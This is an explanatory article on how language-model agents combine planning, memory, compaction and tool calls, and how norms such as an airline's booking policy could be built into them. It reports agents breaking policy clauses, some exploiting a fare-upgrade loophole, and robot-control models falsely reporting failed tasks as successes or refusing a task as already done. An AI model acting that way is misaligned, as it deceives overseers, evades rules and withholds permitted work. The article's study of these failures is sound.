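# Language-Model Agents with Planning, Memory and Tools, and How Norms Could Be Added to Them

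## What is a language-model agent, and what is a norm?

A language-model agent is a computer program that works on a task over many steps, using a large language model to choose each step. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. On its own, the model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, uses some of that text to take actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or booking a seat. The harness then gives the model the result so that the model can choose the next step. Companies use such agents to write software, look things up and deal with customers.

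People who do these jobs work under rules. An airline clerk follows the company's refund policy, remembers that one regular client never wants a flight before eight in the morning, and knows without being told not to joke with someone travelling to a funeral. These rules are all norms, or standards for what someone must, must not or may do in a given context. Software that reasons about norms is older than language models. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) describes the earlier approach, in which researchers wrote norms as symbolic logic and got agents that were brittle and worked only in narrow settings. A language model can take in a norm stated in everyday language, but whether an agent built on one obeys the norm depends on how the agent works.

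### The agent loop

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, give a definition loose enough to cover robots and chatbots alike. At each time step t the agent receives an observation o_t, updates an internal state b, and picks an action a_t:

b_t = u(b_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t = π(b_t)

The function u takes the old state and the new observation and returns the new state. The function π takes that state and returns an action. (Researchers usually call π the agent's "policy". Jahn and colleagues also call it the action function, which is the safer name wherever an organisation's written policies are under discussion too.)

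This scheme also fits systems without a language model, such as a thermostat with a little memory. When the decision-maker is a language model, all three quantities consist mostly of text. The observation is the newest input, such as a customer's message, a record returned by a database search, or an error. The state is the conversation so far, together with the instructions and notes that the harness keeps alongside it. The action is either a message to a person or a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments (a reservation number and a new flight, for example). The harness then executes the request. In the simplest agents, u only adds the newest text to the end of the state. More elaborate agents also shorten the state or store parts of it elsewhere.

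In these equations, the model's choice depends only on b_t and on the habits training left in π. If a norm was in the agent's instructions but the harness has since trimmed it, that norm has no more influence on the next choice than one the agent never received.

The state b_t also differs from the state of the world, because the agent sees only the records it has asked for, not the airline's whole database. To obey a rule about basic-economy tickets, it must first look up the ticket to find out whether the rule applies. In addition, π is usually random, because the model draws each fragment of text from a probability distribution. Two runs from the same state can therefore end in different actions, only one of which complies with the rule.

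### What counts as a norm

A norm can guide people without being codified. For example, *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) counts the rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation as norms.

For anyone who wants to give norms to a machine, a finer breakdown helps. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in the Gifford Archives' *The Analysis of Norms*, took apart the kind of norm that one party issues to another and found six components. Three of them make up what von Wright called the norm-kernel, which all or nearly all types of norm share:

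- the character, which is "ought", "may" or "must not";
- the content, which is the act or activity in question;
- the condition of application, which is the context in which the norm has a bearing. "Shut the window if it starts raining" has a bearing only when there is an open window and rain.

The remaining components are the authority who issues the norm, the subject who is to follow it, and the occasion or occasions for which it holds. Von Wright thought that only issued norms have these components.

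An obligation is a norm that the agent must do something, a prohibition is a norm that it must not, and a permission is a norm that it may. Forbidding an act amounts to obliging the agent to refrain from it, so obligation and prohibition can each be defined in terms of the other: F(a) = O(not a). Von Wright declined to settle whether "permitted" just means "not forbidden", and kept a separate symbol for permission. The distinction matters when an agent meets a case its rules do not cover. The agent can go ahead if anything not forbidden is permitted, but it should stop and ask if permission must be explicitly granted.

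An agent violates a norm when the norm's condition of application holds and the agent does the forbidden act or omits the required one. An agent cannot violate a permission, only leave it unused. A sanction is a penalty or criticism that follows a violation, such as a fine or a telling-off. Von Wright held that sanction is essential to every issued norm. This is hard to apply to software agents, because an airline cannot fine its chatbot, and an agent that receives a complaint in one conversation starts the next with no record of it unless the harness has stored one.

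"Norm" also has a statistical sense. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) follows the psychologist Robert Cialdini in separating descriptive norms from injunctive norms. Descriptive norms reflect what most people do in a situation, such as shaking hands on meeting, while injunctive norms concern what people ought or ought not to do, such as not smoking indoors. An agent that watches people gets direct evidence only of what they do, which can mislead it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who took to hunting alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though they hunted alone because of that norm.

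The same encyclopedia entry describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Driving on the customary side of the road is a descriptive norm because people may do it solely because they expect others to, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' piece on Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* explains. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but is neither kind of norm, because people would do it whatever others did.

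Norms also differ from goals and preferences. A goal is an outcome to bring about, such as getting the customer onto Thursday's flight. A preference ranks outcomes, such as an aisle seat above a middle one, and an agent can trade one preference off against another. A norm rules out certain ways of reaching the goal, no matter how highly the agent would otherwise rate them, and sometimes rules out the goal itself. A preference can become a norm, as when a customer who likes aisle seats tells the agent never to book any other kind.

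Social norms, users' standing instructions and written policies all have a character, a content and a condition of application. They differ in where they come from and who backs them.

| | Social norm | User's standing instruction | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | No jokes with a bereaved traveller | Never book a flight before 8 a.m. | No changes to basic-economy flights |
| Source | Unplanned, out of people's dealings with each other | One person | An organisation |
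| Authority | The shared expectations of a group | The user, over their own affairs | The organisation, over work done in its name |
| Usual route to the agent | Training text, observation, criticism | A conversation, perhaps weeks old | A document in the agent's input |

Von Wright's component of occasion determines whether an instruction is "standing". "Open the window now" is finished once the window is open, while "shut the window whenever it starts raining" applies on an unlimited number of occasions, so an agent must have it available each time the rain starts. Von Wright also excluded requests, advice and warnings from the class of norms, so a customer who asks for a change gives the agent a goal but does not overrule the airline.

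Jahn and colleagues rely on this common form. Their worked example is ethical (a therapy chatbot), but they hold that the same framework can handle law, cultural conventions and organisational policies. They seem right about the form, but some norms are much harder to apply in practice than others. An agent can check a database field to see whether a reservation is in basic economy, but it has to gather from the conversation whether the traveller is bereaved.

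### An airline agent and its policy

An example is a customer-service agent that books, changes and cancels flights for an airline. Under its written policy, which is a few pages long, the agent must not modify basic-economy flights. It must also list the details of any action that updates the booking database and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before taking that action.

A customer writes in asking to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. This message is the agent's first observation. The agent asks for the customer's user ID and reservation number, looks up the reservation with a tool, and finds that the ticket is basic economy. The condition of the prohibition now holds, so the agent should refuse. If the ticket had been ordinary economy, the prohibition would not have applied, and the agent would have had to describe the change and wait for the customer's "yes" before making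 it.

The booking software does not enforce any of this. The policy states that the system does not check the rules on flight changes, so a forbidden request goes through if the agent sends it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent on a 26-billion-parameter model with the policy in its instructions and no other safeguard. Of the agent's 353 state-changing calls (calls that alter something, here the bookings), 234 (66.3%) broke the policy clauses the study checked. The rate falls to 36.8% if the confirmation rule, a single sentence, is read more permissively, so that one "yes" covers a batch of changes. The model is also small by 2026 standards, so the figure should not be applied to the best agents.

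The ban on changing basic-economy flights is also less clear than it looks. Another clause lets every reservation, including basic economy, change cabin as long as the flights stay the same. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found no rule in the policy on whether a customer may pay to upgrade to economy and then change the flight, and found that some agents tried this while others refused. In von Wright's terms, the prohibition's condition of application is a fact that the agent can change by an act the policy permits.

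### The test environment: τ²-bench

The airline is fictional and belongs to τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench"), a test environment that Barres, Dong and colleagues (*τ²-Bench*, 2025) built as the successor to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark. The airline part has 50 tasks, a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and twelve tools, six that only read the database and six that write to it. τ²-bench also has retail and telecom parts. In the telecom part, customers have tools too and can toggle a phone's airplane mode when the agent suggests it, whereas airline customers can only talk.

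A second language model plays the customer from a script. In one script, the customer is Sophia Silva, who wants to book again a flight she once took from Chicago to Philadelphia but does not know its number. She wants to bring a second passenger unless the price exceeds $500, and she will pay only with a single travel certificate. The agent learns these details only if the simulated customer mentions them. The agent's input begins with brief general instructions and the full text of the policy, and at each turn it may send a message or make a tool call, but not both.

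When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent told the customer whatever the task required. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline task counts as a success only if both checks pass. For the customer with the basic-economy ticket, the database should remain unchanged, so a polite refusal counts as a success. Scoring by final state needs no human judge, but it can miss that the agent made a correct change without asking first.

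The simulated customer is a source of noise. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 100 airline conversations, and in 13 of them the customer model made an error serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task. The tasks also had faults, many of which are corrected in *𝜏³-Bench*, released in 2026 by Sierra, the company behind the series. Cao counted 29 changed airline tasks out of 50, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable. The policy text, including the rules about basic economy and confirmation, did not change.

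### Measuring consistency: pass^k

Since the agent's choices are partly random, one run per task reveals little about whether it can be relied on. The usual measure is pass^k ("pass hat k"), the share of tasks an agent completes in all of k repeated trials. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes c. The estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

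where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the proportion of all possible groups of k trials that contain nothing but successes. Averaging it over the tasks gives the benchmark score.

In one of Cao's results, for example, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeded in three of four trials on airline task 5, so its pass^1 is 3/4. For k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. For k = 4, the only possible group is all four trials, which includes the failure, so pass^4 is 0.

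The measure is deliberately strict. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.8 on each independent trial, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for the same agent and k = 4 is above 0.99. Pass@k suits programming because a programmer can discard three bad drafts and keep the good one, but it is too lenient for an agent that changes airline bookings, where wrong changes can't simply be discarded.

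How fast the score falls as k grows shows whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or fails unpredictably. An agent that always completes 40 of the 50 airline tasks and never completes the other ten has a pass^1 of 0.8 and a pass^4 of 0.8. An agent with a 0.8 chance on every task has the same pass^1 but a pass^4 of 0.41. Developers can find and study the tasks that the first agent fails, whereas the second may break a rule in one run that it followed in another. Real agents can be very erratic. In Yu and colleagues' runs on τ²-bench without added safeguards, pass^5 was only about half of pass^1.

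## How do planning, memory and tool calling work together?

Researchers described early language-model agents as sets of modules. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) described the designs of the time using four modules: profile, memory, planning and action. The profile is the agent's role, such as customer-service agent for an airline, and is usually a few lines in its instructions. Memory stores what the agent has observed and done, planning breaks the task into steps, and action turns the decision into an output with effects outside the model. The profile shapes memory and planning, and all three shape the action. Two years later, *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) still used the same four modules.

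The scheme is still a fair list of the jobs an agent has to do, but it is a poor match for the code of current agents. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, the coordination of subagents, and ways for users to extend the system. Planning is not among them, nor is it among the four core elements in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), which are loop, tools, context and control. Agents still plan, but mostly in text that the model writes.

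Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that write software. The basic loop also applies to an airline's customer-service agent, but the software agents' thresholds and tool counts may not.

### The loop in code

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, wrote out the loop that Codex and most other popular agents share:

1. The harness starts the agent's state with the system prompt (a fixed block of instructions) and descriptions of the tools.
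2. It waits for a message from the user and adds it to the state.
3. If the state has grown too long for the context window, it shortens the state.
4. It sends the state to the model, which returns some text and perhaps some tool calls. The harness adds these to the state.
5. If there are tool calls, the harness executes them, adds the results and goes back to step 3.
6. If there are none, it shows the text to the user and goes back to step 2.

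One user message can trigger dozens of passes through steps 3 to 5, and in each pass the model's only input is the text it receives in step 4.

A working harness can be very short. Mini-SWE-agent, one of the eleven systems, consists of a loop and a single tool, written in about 100 lines of code. Barbaste and colleagues note that its scores on a standard programming benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the comparison mixes different models and dates. Much of the additional code in large harnesses handles safety, cost and error recovery. Gemini CLI, for instance, aborts the loop after five identical tool calls in a row.

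### Planning: from separate code to the model's own text

The loop descends from a method called ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"). Before it, researchers had mostly studied two abilities separately: writing out a chain of reasoning before an answer, and choosing actions in an environment. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined them by enlarging the set of things the model may do at each step:

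Â = A ∪ L

Here A is the set of actions in the environment, such as a search, and L is the set of all possible pieces of text. An action from L is a "thought". It changes nothing in the environment and produces no observation. It only extends the context that the model reads next:

c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)

A plan in this scheme is text that the model wrote earlier and can now read, but nothing forces the next action to follow the plan.

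Yao and colleagues prompted a 540-billion-parameter model with a few solved examples. On Fever, a test of whether Wikipedia supports a given claim, ReAct, which combines reasoning with actions, scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. Among the failures that the researchers read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of those from reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, often because the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

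Researchers disagree about why ReAct prompting worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the gains came from the close resemblance between the solved examples and the test problems, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. This weakens the 2022 evidence, but an agent still has to interleave whenever its next step depends on information it must first look up, such as a fare class.

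Other early methods put more of the planning into code around the model. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups them under decomposition, plan selection, external modules, reflection and memory. In decomposition, the model lists subtasks and then works through them. Plan selection compares alternatives. In Tree of Thoughts, for example, the model proposes several next steps and rates them, and an ordinary search algorithm chooses which branch to extend. This kind of search suits puzzles better than airline bookings, because an agent can compare flights before booking but shouldn't book several to see which works out best. An external module can be a classical planner, which solves the task after the model translates it into a formal planning language. The model then translates the solution back.

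Wang and colleagues also separated planning with feedback from planning without it. An agent without feedback writes a plan and carries it out without changing it, while an agent with feedback revises its plan after an error message, a person's correction or criticism from a second model. They considered planning without feedback suitable mainly for simple tasks, because an agent can rarely anticipate everything at the start.

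By 2026 much of this outer machinery had disappeared from the agents that people use most. Ten of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined simply alternate between model calls and tool calls. One of them, Pi, deliberately leaves out a planner and a reflection step. The harnesses instead have a setting for how much the model should reason before it answers, with five levels in Mistral Vibe and seven in Pi. The "ultra" level in Codex also makes the agent delegate subtasks automatically. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), by contrast, found that most of the thirteen coding agents it studied combine several kinds of loop, such as retrying, testing and repairing, or tree search. The two samples differ, though, since *Inside the Scaffold* leans towards systems built for benchmarks and leaves out Claude Code. Source code also can't show how well a model plans when its harness has no planner.

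Agents still write explicit plans in "plan mode". In Mistral Vibe's version, the agent may write only to the plan file. To get permission to change anything else, it must call a tool that submits the plan for review. The plan seems to exist more to give a person something to approve than to help the model think.

Planning inside the model has a drawback for anyone who cares about norms, because harnesses don't always keep the model's reasoning. Gemini CLI, for example, removes the model's thoughts so that it can reuse cached input. If the model works out in its reasoning that a ticket is basic economy and can't be changed, that conclusion may be missing from its next input unless the model also wrote it in a message or a note.

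### Memory: writing, managing and reading

The equations for the agent loop had a single state, b. Systems with long-term memory split it into the text that the model reads now and a store outside the context window. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes the result as a cycle of writing, managing and reading:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

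At step t, the agent receives an input x_t. The function R retrieves whatever seems relevant from the memory M_t, and the policy π chooses an action based on the input, the retrieved memories and the current goals g_t. Then U updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback o_t from the environment and any reward r_t. In a good system, U also removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes old entries. A mistake in the update lasts because later decisions depend on the faulty entry and lead to new entries.

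Du distinguishes four kinds of memory. Working memory is whatever is in the context window. Episodic memory records particular events, such as a customer's complaint on 3 March. Semantic memory holds general facts drawn from those events, such as the customer's dislike of early flights. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things.

When the store is large, the harness has to pick which entries to show the model. Wang and colleagues summarise the usual rule as choosing the memory m with the highest weighted score for a query q:

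m* = argmax [α·recency(q, m) + β·relevance(q, m) + γ·importance(m)]

Relevance is usually a similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Suppose a customer said months ago never to book flights before eight, and asked yesterday about baggage. The old instruction might score 0.1 for recency, 0.9 for relevance and 0.8 for importance, and the baggage question 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2. With equal weights, the instruction totals 1.8 and the question 1.5, so the instruction ranks higher. If the designer doubles the weight on recency, the totals become 1.9 and 2.5. The instruction then ranks lower and may never reach the model.

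Coding agents tend to use something simpler. The runtimes that Barbaste and colleagues audited all search code with ordinary text search rather than embeddings, and their harnesses find and load instruction files automatically. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) describes Claude Code as a hybrid, which loads a project's standing guidance at the start and fetches other information when a step needs it. A rule in the standing guidance is therefore in the model's context from the start, while a rule stored elsewhere is added only if a search finds it.

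Procedures often come as skills, which are reusable packages of know-how. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure, T is the test for when to stop, and R is the interface through which the agent calls the skill. C does the same job as a norm's condition of application. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says skills are needed because a tool provides an operation but no guidance on when to use it or what to do if it fails. In one benchmark cited in *SoK*, skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. To save space, some harnesses show the model only a skill's name and description until the model loads the rest, so a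 rule in the body of a skill has no effect if the model never opens it.

Memory can matter a great deal when tasks span several sessions. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that build on earlier sessions, replacing an agent's active memory with only a long context window cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

### Compaction

A long task eventually overflows the context window. Models also tend to reason worse as their input grows, so harnesses usually compact the history before reaching the hard limit. When the state passes a threshold, the harness has a model summarise the history, then restarts the loop with the summary in place of that history.

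Systems differ in when they summarise their history and what they keep. Gemini CLI summarises when the history exceeds half of the model's limit and keeps the latest 30% word for word. Claude Code waits until the state is within about 13,000 tokens (fragments of text) of filling the usable window, and afterwards reloads up to five files. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back beside the summary to preserve the original goals. Some systems select what to keep instead of summarising, for instance by dropping the outputs of old tool calls.

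Most harnesses keep the full transcript on disk but don't go back to it for each new step, because summarizing it afresh each time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would need a new one for every query. Instead, each compaction works on the output of the previous one, so details that one summary omits, which can include a user's standing instruction, aren't restored automatically.

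Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. This shows that a summariser can lose information even when told that it matters. It doesn't show that a single short rule would be lost, because a long list of arbitrary items is about the hardest content to summarise.

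### Tools

A model learns what tools it has from schemas, which the harness places in its input. According to the documentation of Model Context Protocol, a definition contains a name, a description and an input schema that lists the expected arguments and their types. With invented names and without the bookkeeping fields, a tool call that changes a flight might look like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
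 "params": {"name": "change_flight",
            "arguments": {"reservation": "QX41TB",
                          "flight": "FL218",
                          "date": "2026-12-10"}}}
```

In the protocol's format, a tool's result consists of content and a flag for whether an error occurred, as in the weather look-up example in Model Context Protocol (2026). The model therefore receives errors as text it can respond to, and they often prompt it to replan.

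The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard that lets any compliant agent use any compliant tool server without custom code for each pair. Eight of the eleven systems in Barbaste and colleagues' study support it. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, a server could store a shopping cart in a session. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) recommends that the server instead return an identifier for the cart, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The identifier is then visible to the model and to any program that inspects the call. The revised protocol also lets a server respond to a call by requesting input, such as confirmation before deleting three files, and wait for the reply before it proceeds.

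The 2026 revision also allows input schemas to contain conditions and alternatives. A schema could require a valid date or limit the cabin to three values, but it could not by itself express the airline's ban on changing basic-economy flights, because the fare class is in the database, not in the tool call's arguments.

One tool starts a subagent, a second run of the loop with its own context window, prompt and permissions. This keeps the details of a subtask out of the main agent's window, but the subagent has only the information it receives. Codex can pass on the full history or just the last few turns. If it passes on only the last few turns, the subagent may not receive a rule that the user stated early in the conversation.

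### One airline task from start to finish

Suppose the customer who wants to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday has an ordinary economy ticket and once told the airline never to book a flight that leaves before 8 a.m. The τ²-bench airline agent has no tool for remembering past conversations, so this example adds one. Each row shows one call to the model.

| Call | What is new in the model's input | What the model produces | What contributes |
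|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, policy, tool schemas and the customer's request | A message asking for the user ID and reservation number | Instructions |
| 2 | The ID and number | A call to look up the reservation | Tools |
| 3 | The record, which shows ordinary economy | A call to search memory for this customer | Planning: the ban does not apply, so the task continues |
| 4 | A note: no flights before 8 a.m. | A call to search Thursday's flights | Memory |
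| 5 | Flights at 6:40, 10:15 and 17:30 | A message giving the details of the 10:15 and asking for a "yes" | Memory and policy |
| 6 | The customer's "yes" | A call to change the booking to the 10:15 | Tools |
| 7 | An error: the 10:15 is now full | A message giving the details of the 17:30 and asking for a "yes" | Replanning and policy |
| 8 | The customer's "yes" | A call to change the booking to the 17:30 | Tools |
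| 9 | The updated reservation | A message telling the customer that the change is done | Tool result |

The second column lists only what is new. The model also receives everything from the earlier rows, so by the last call it is processing the policy for the ninth time. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this repetition as a main reason agents cost so much more to run than single answers, since each step's output adds to the next step's input.

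Two of the steps are easy to get wrong. In call 7, the customer has already said "yes", but to a different flight. An agent that aimed only to finish the task might book the 17:30 at once, and the booking system would accept it. In call 3, the model has to apply the rule on basic economy, but its visible output is just another look-up, which could have been the same if the model had skipped the rule.

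### A household robot with plans and memories

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, built an agent that combines planning, memory and tool calling, and measured how well it worked. It controls a simulated one-armed robot in a home with a kitchen and a living room. Four tools let it look around, move, grab and place things. Two more let it write plans on a scratchpad and reread them. Another searches its episodic memory, and the last ends the task and stores a report with the agent's own judgment of whether it succeeded. The harness contains no replanning code. When a tool reports a failure, such as an occupied shelf, the model reads the message and usually tries something else.

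The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a set of shelves. The second was to swap the mug and the cube, which requires a temporary place for one of them because the robot can hold only one object at a time. The researchers checked the outcome in the simulator.

| Model | Shelving: success (runs) | Swapping: success (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% (84) | 44.4% (81) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% (18) | 100% (16) |
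| Qwen3 Coder | 80% (400) | 66.2% (320) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% (311) | 75.5% (306) |

These are models from 2025, and the last two ran in compressed versions, so the success rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. Every model that had failures sometimes reported them as successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every run. Some models also refused the second task on the mistaken grounds that it was already finished.

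These false beliefs then went into memory. With up to three past runs to draw on, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek succeeded slightly more often, while Qwen improved on the first task and got worse on the second. Shaji and colleagues suspect that the wrongly labelled reports were the cause. Memory reduced the number of tool calls on average, but the objects and the robot started in the same places every time, which strongly favours memory. An agent that recorded its own compliance with a policy could make the same mistake and store "customer confirmed" when the customer had not.

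### Where outside code can step in

The harness handles all the text that enters and leaves the model, so a programmer can add code at several points without changing the model. Many harnesses provide hooks for this purpose, which are places where a user's own program runs when a certain event occurs. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counts twelve types of event in the harness Qwen Code, eleven in Gemini CLI and seven in OpenCode. For norms, five points matter most:

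- Input assembly. Before each call, code can add a policy clause, repeat a reminder or take away a tool. Mistral Vibe runs a series of such checks before every turn. This changes what the model reads but can't make it comply, as Yu and colleagues' airline runs showed.
- Memory writes. Code can reject, correct or label an entry before the harness stores it. For the household robot, a comparison with the simulator would have caught the false reports of success. Compaction also belongs here, and Gemini CLI has a hook that runs just before it.
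- Plan text. A program, a second model or a person can read a plan file or scratchpad and send it back for changes. This works only for plans that the model writes down where the harness can read them, and the agent may depart from an approved plan later.
- Proposed tool calls. Between the model's request and its execution, nothing has happened in the world yet, so fixed code can still stop the action whatever the model has written. Pi, for example, refuses to run any tool call from a message that was cut off at the length limit, because incomplete arguments can look valid. Harnesses can hold back messages too: one called Hermes blocks a final answer if the agent has changed code without testing it.
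- Tool results. Code can add to a result before the model reads it, as OpenCode does when it attaches error reports to every file edit. After a state-changing call this comes too late to prevent a violation. After a look-up it can come just in time, since the harness could attach the clause on basic economy to the reservation record before the model chooses its next step.

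## What would a normative agent have to be able to do?

Code at any of these five points can apply a norm only after someone has found the norm, written it down and worked out when it applies. In 2024, Savarimuthu and colleagues proposed that the agent should do this work itself. Their vision paper presents a design and a worked example but no experiments, so evidence for or against its parts must come from other work. The design starts from Wang and colleagues' four modules and adds normative abilities to memory, planning and action.

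### Discovery, reasoning and conformance

Norm discovery means finding out which norms exist in a group or setting. A general-purpose model has learned many everyday norms from its training text, and an agent can draw on them by prompting the model. For norms specific to a domain or culture, Savarimuthu and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, on norms that people have collected and labelled. But if a group's norms change after fine-tuning, the model won't reflect the change until it is trained again. The planning module should therefore also recognise sanctions, such as a scolding, work out what the agent did wrong and infer a rule. The agent then saves the rule in its memory, so nobody has to retrain the model.

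Norm reasoning starts once the agent has some norms. Its central task is norm identification, or working out which known norm applies to the present situation, and this too belongs to the planning module. The paper lists three ways to use a model for it:

- describe the situation and ask which norm applies;
- describe the situation and a norm, and ask whether that norm applies;
- ask a series of questions to draw out more about the norm.

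Asking about a given norm suits the airline's written policy, because the harness already has the clauses and can go through them. Nobody has a full list of the social norms for talking to a bereaved traveller, so the agent would have to ask the open question there. A series of questions helps when the first description leaves out something important. Delphi, an early system, gave one-sentence descriptions labels such as "rude" or "ok" without using the surrounding context. ClarifyDelphi was trained to ask for the missing facts.

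Norm conformance, which belongs to the action module, means choosing actions that comply with the applicable norms. Earlier language research produced only text describing a suitable action, whereas an agent has to carry the action out. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggested retrieving guidance and having the model choose from a set of norm-aligned actions. That leaves much of the problem unsolved, because something must first separate the compliant actions from the rest.

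### A robot asked for scissors

The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that looks after a child in the child's home. The child, who is not yet three, asks for a large pair of scissors to cut up some paper and colour the pieces. Rosie knows some generic norms but not everything that follows from them, so it consults a language model trained on childcare scenarios. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. Rosie asks whether fetching the scissors would violate any norms, and learns that it would violate two.
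2. It seeks an explanation of those norms.
3. It asks for an alternative that gives the child what it wants without a violation.
4. It turns the model's answer into a reply to the child: Rosie will ask the child's mother whether they may use safety scissors.

The planning module then has to produce actions that match the reply. Rosie gets the mother's consent, fetches the safety scissors and hands them over. It also stores the specific norms it has just learned.

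The example shows how one request can draw on several abilities, assuming each step works. The paper describes no check that the model named the right two norms or that the robot's actions match its promise. The stored rule against giving this child large scissors is sensible now but would be wrong in ten years, so Rosie would need to store the child's age as part of the condition.

### Spreading, enforcing and explaining norms

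Savarimuthu and colleagues also listed abilities that earlier language research had hardly studied. The table lists them with the basic abilities, using the airline agent as the example. A dash in the last column means that the paper names no module.

| Ability | What the airline agent would have to work out | Module |
|---|---|---|
| Norm discovery | What rules do this airline and its customers have? | Planning; memory stores the results |
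| Sanction recognition | Is this complaint a response to something I did wrong? | Planning |
| Norm identification | Does the basic-economy ban apply to this ticket? | Planning |
| Violation detection | Did changing the flight without a "yes" break a rule? | – |
| Norm conformance | Which of my possible next actions comply? | Action |
| Norm spreading | How do I convince another agent that this rule is in force? | – |
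| Norm enforcement | What should I do about an agent that ignores it? | – |
| Explanation | Why did I refuse this change and offer another? | – |
| Fast or slow reasoning | Can I reuse a stored answer, or must I think this through? | Memory for fast answers |

To convince others of a norm, an agent needs evidence, such as signs that the norm is in force and the penalty for ignoring it. The language model could supply this evidence and could also interpret sanctions. Older simulations represented a sanction as a bare signal, without specifying where it came from or why anyone would impose it.

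*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that reward or punishment can maintain a norm only if the agent has a stake (something it acts as if it cares about) that others can affect. Bădică and colleagues summarise an experiment in which explicit punishment helped cooperation spread among language-model agents sharing a restaurant bill. But the researchers had assigned each agent a strategy, such as refusing to cooperate until punished, so the agents' sensitivity to punishment came from their instructions.

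Anagnou and Salge make a related criticism of the whole line of work, in which they include the 2024 proposal. They call building human normative abilities into agents a promising route to alignment, but say the research covers the norms people put in, not those that groups of models produce on their own. The omission matters little to an airline that wants its policy obeyed, but matters more if thousands of booking agents deal with one another and settle into habits nobody chose.

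The split between fast and slow reasoning matches how people apply norms. A person greets a colleague without deliberating but has to think about what to say at an unfamiliar ceremony. An agent could keep well-known norms in local memory and query the model only about the rest, which would save time and money. But it would have difficulty telling which kind of case it faces, since the airline agent may handle a hundred routine changes and then one that only looks routine.

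The list omits one useful ability, which is using norms to interpret requests. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues point out in *Where Norms and References Collide* that a robot sometimes can't understand a request without them. If a guest asks for "the glass" and the table holds one clean glass and one half-finished by somebody else, the robot can use the norm against sharing drinks to work out that the guest means the clean one.

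### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Researchers had been building norm-following agents for more than twenty years before this proposal, often using the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that BDI agents come from the tradition of logical reasoning and pursue goals through actions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true (the ticket is ordinary economy). Desires are states it would like to bring about (the customer is on Thursday's flight). Intentions are the desires it has committed to and its plans for achieving them. On each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs, decides what to pursue and executes part of a plan.

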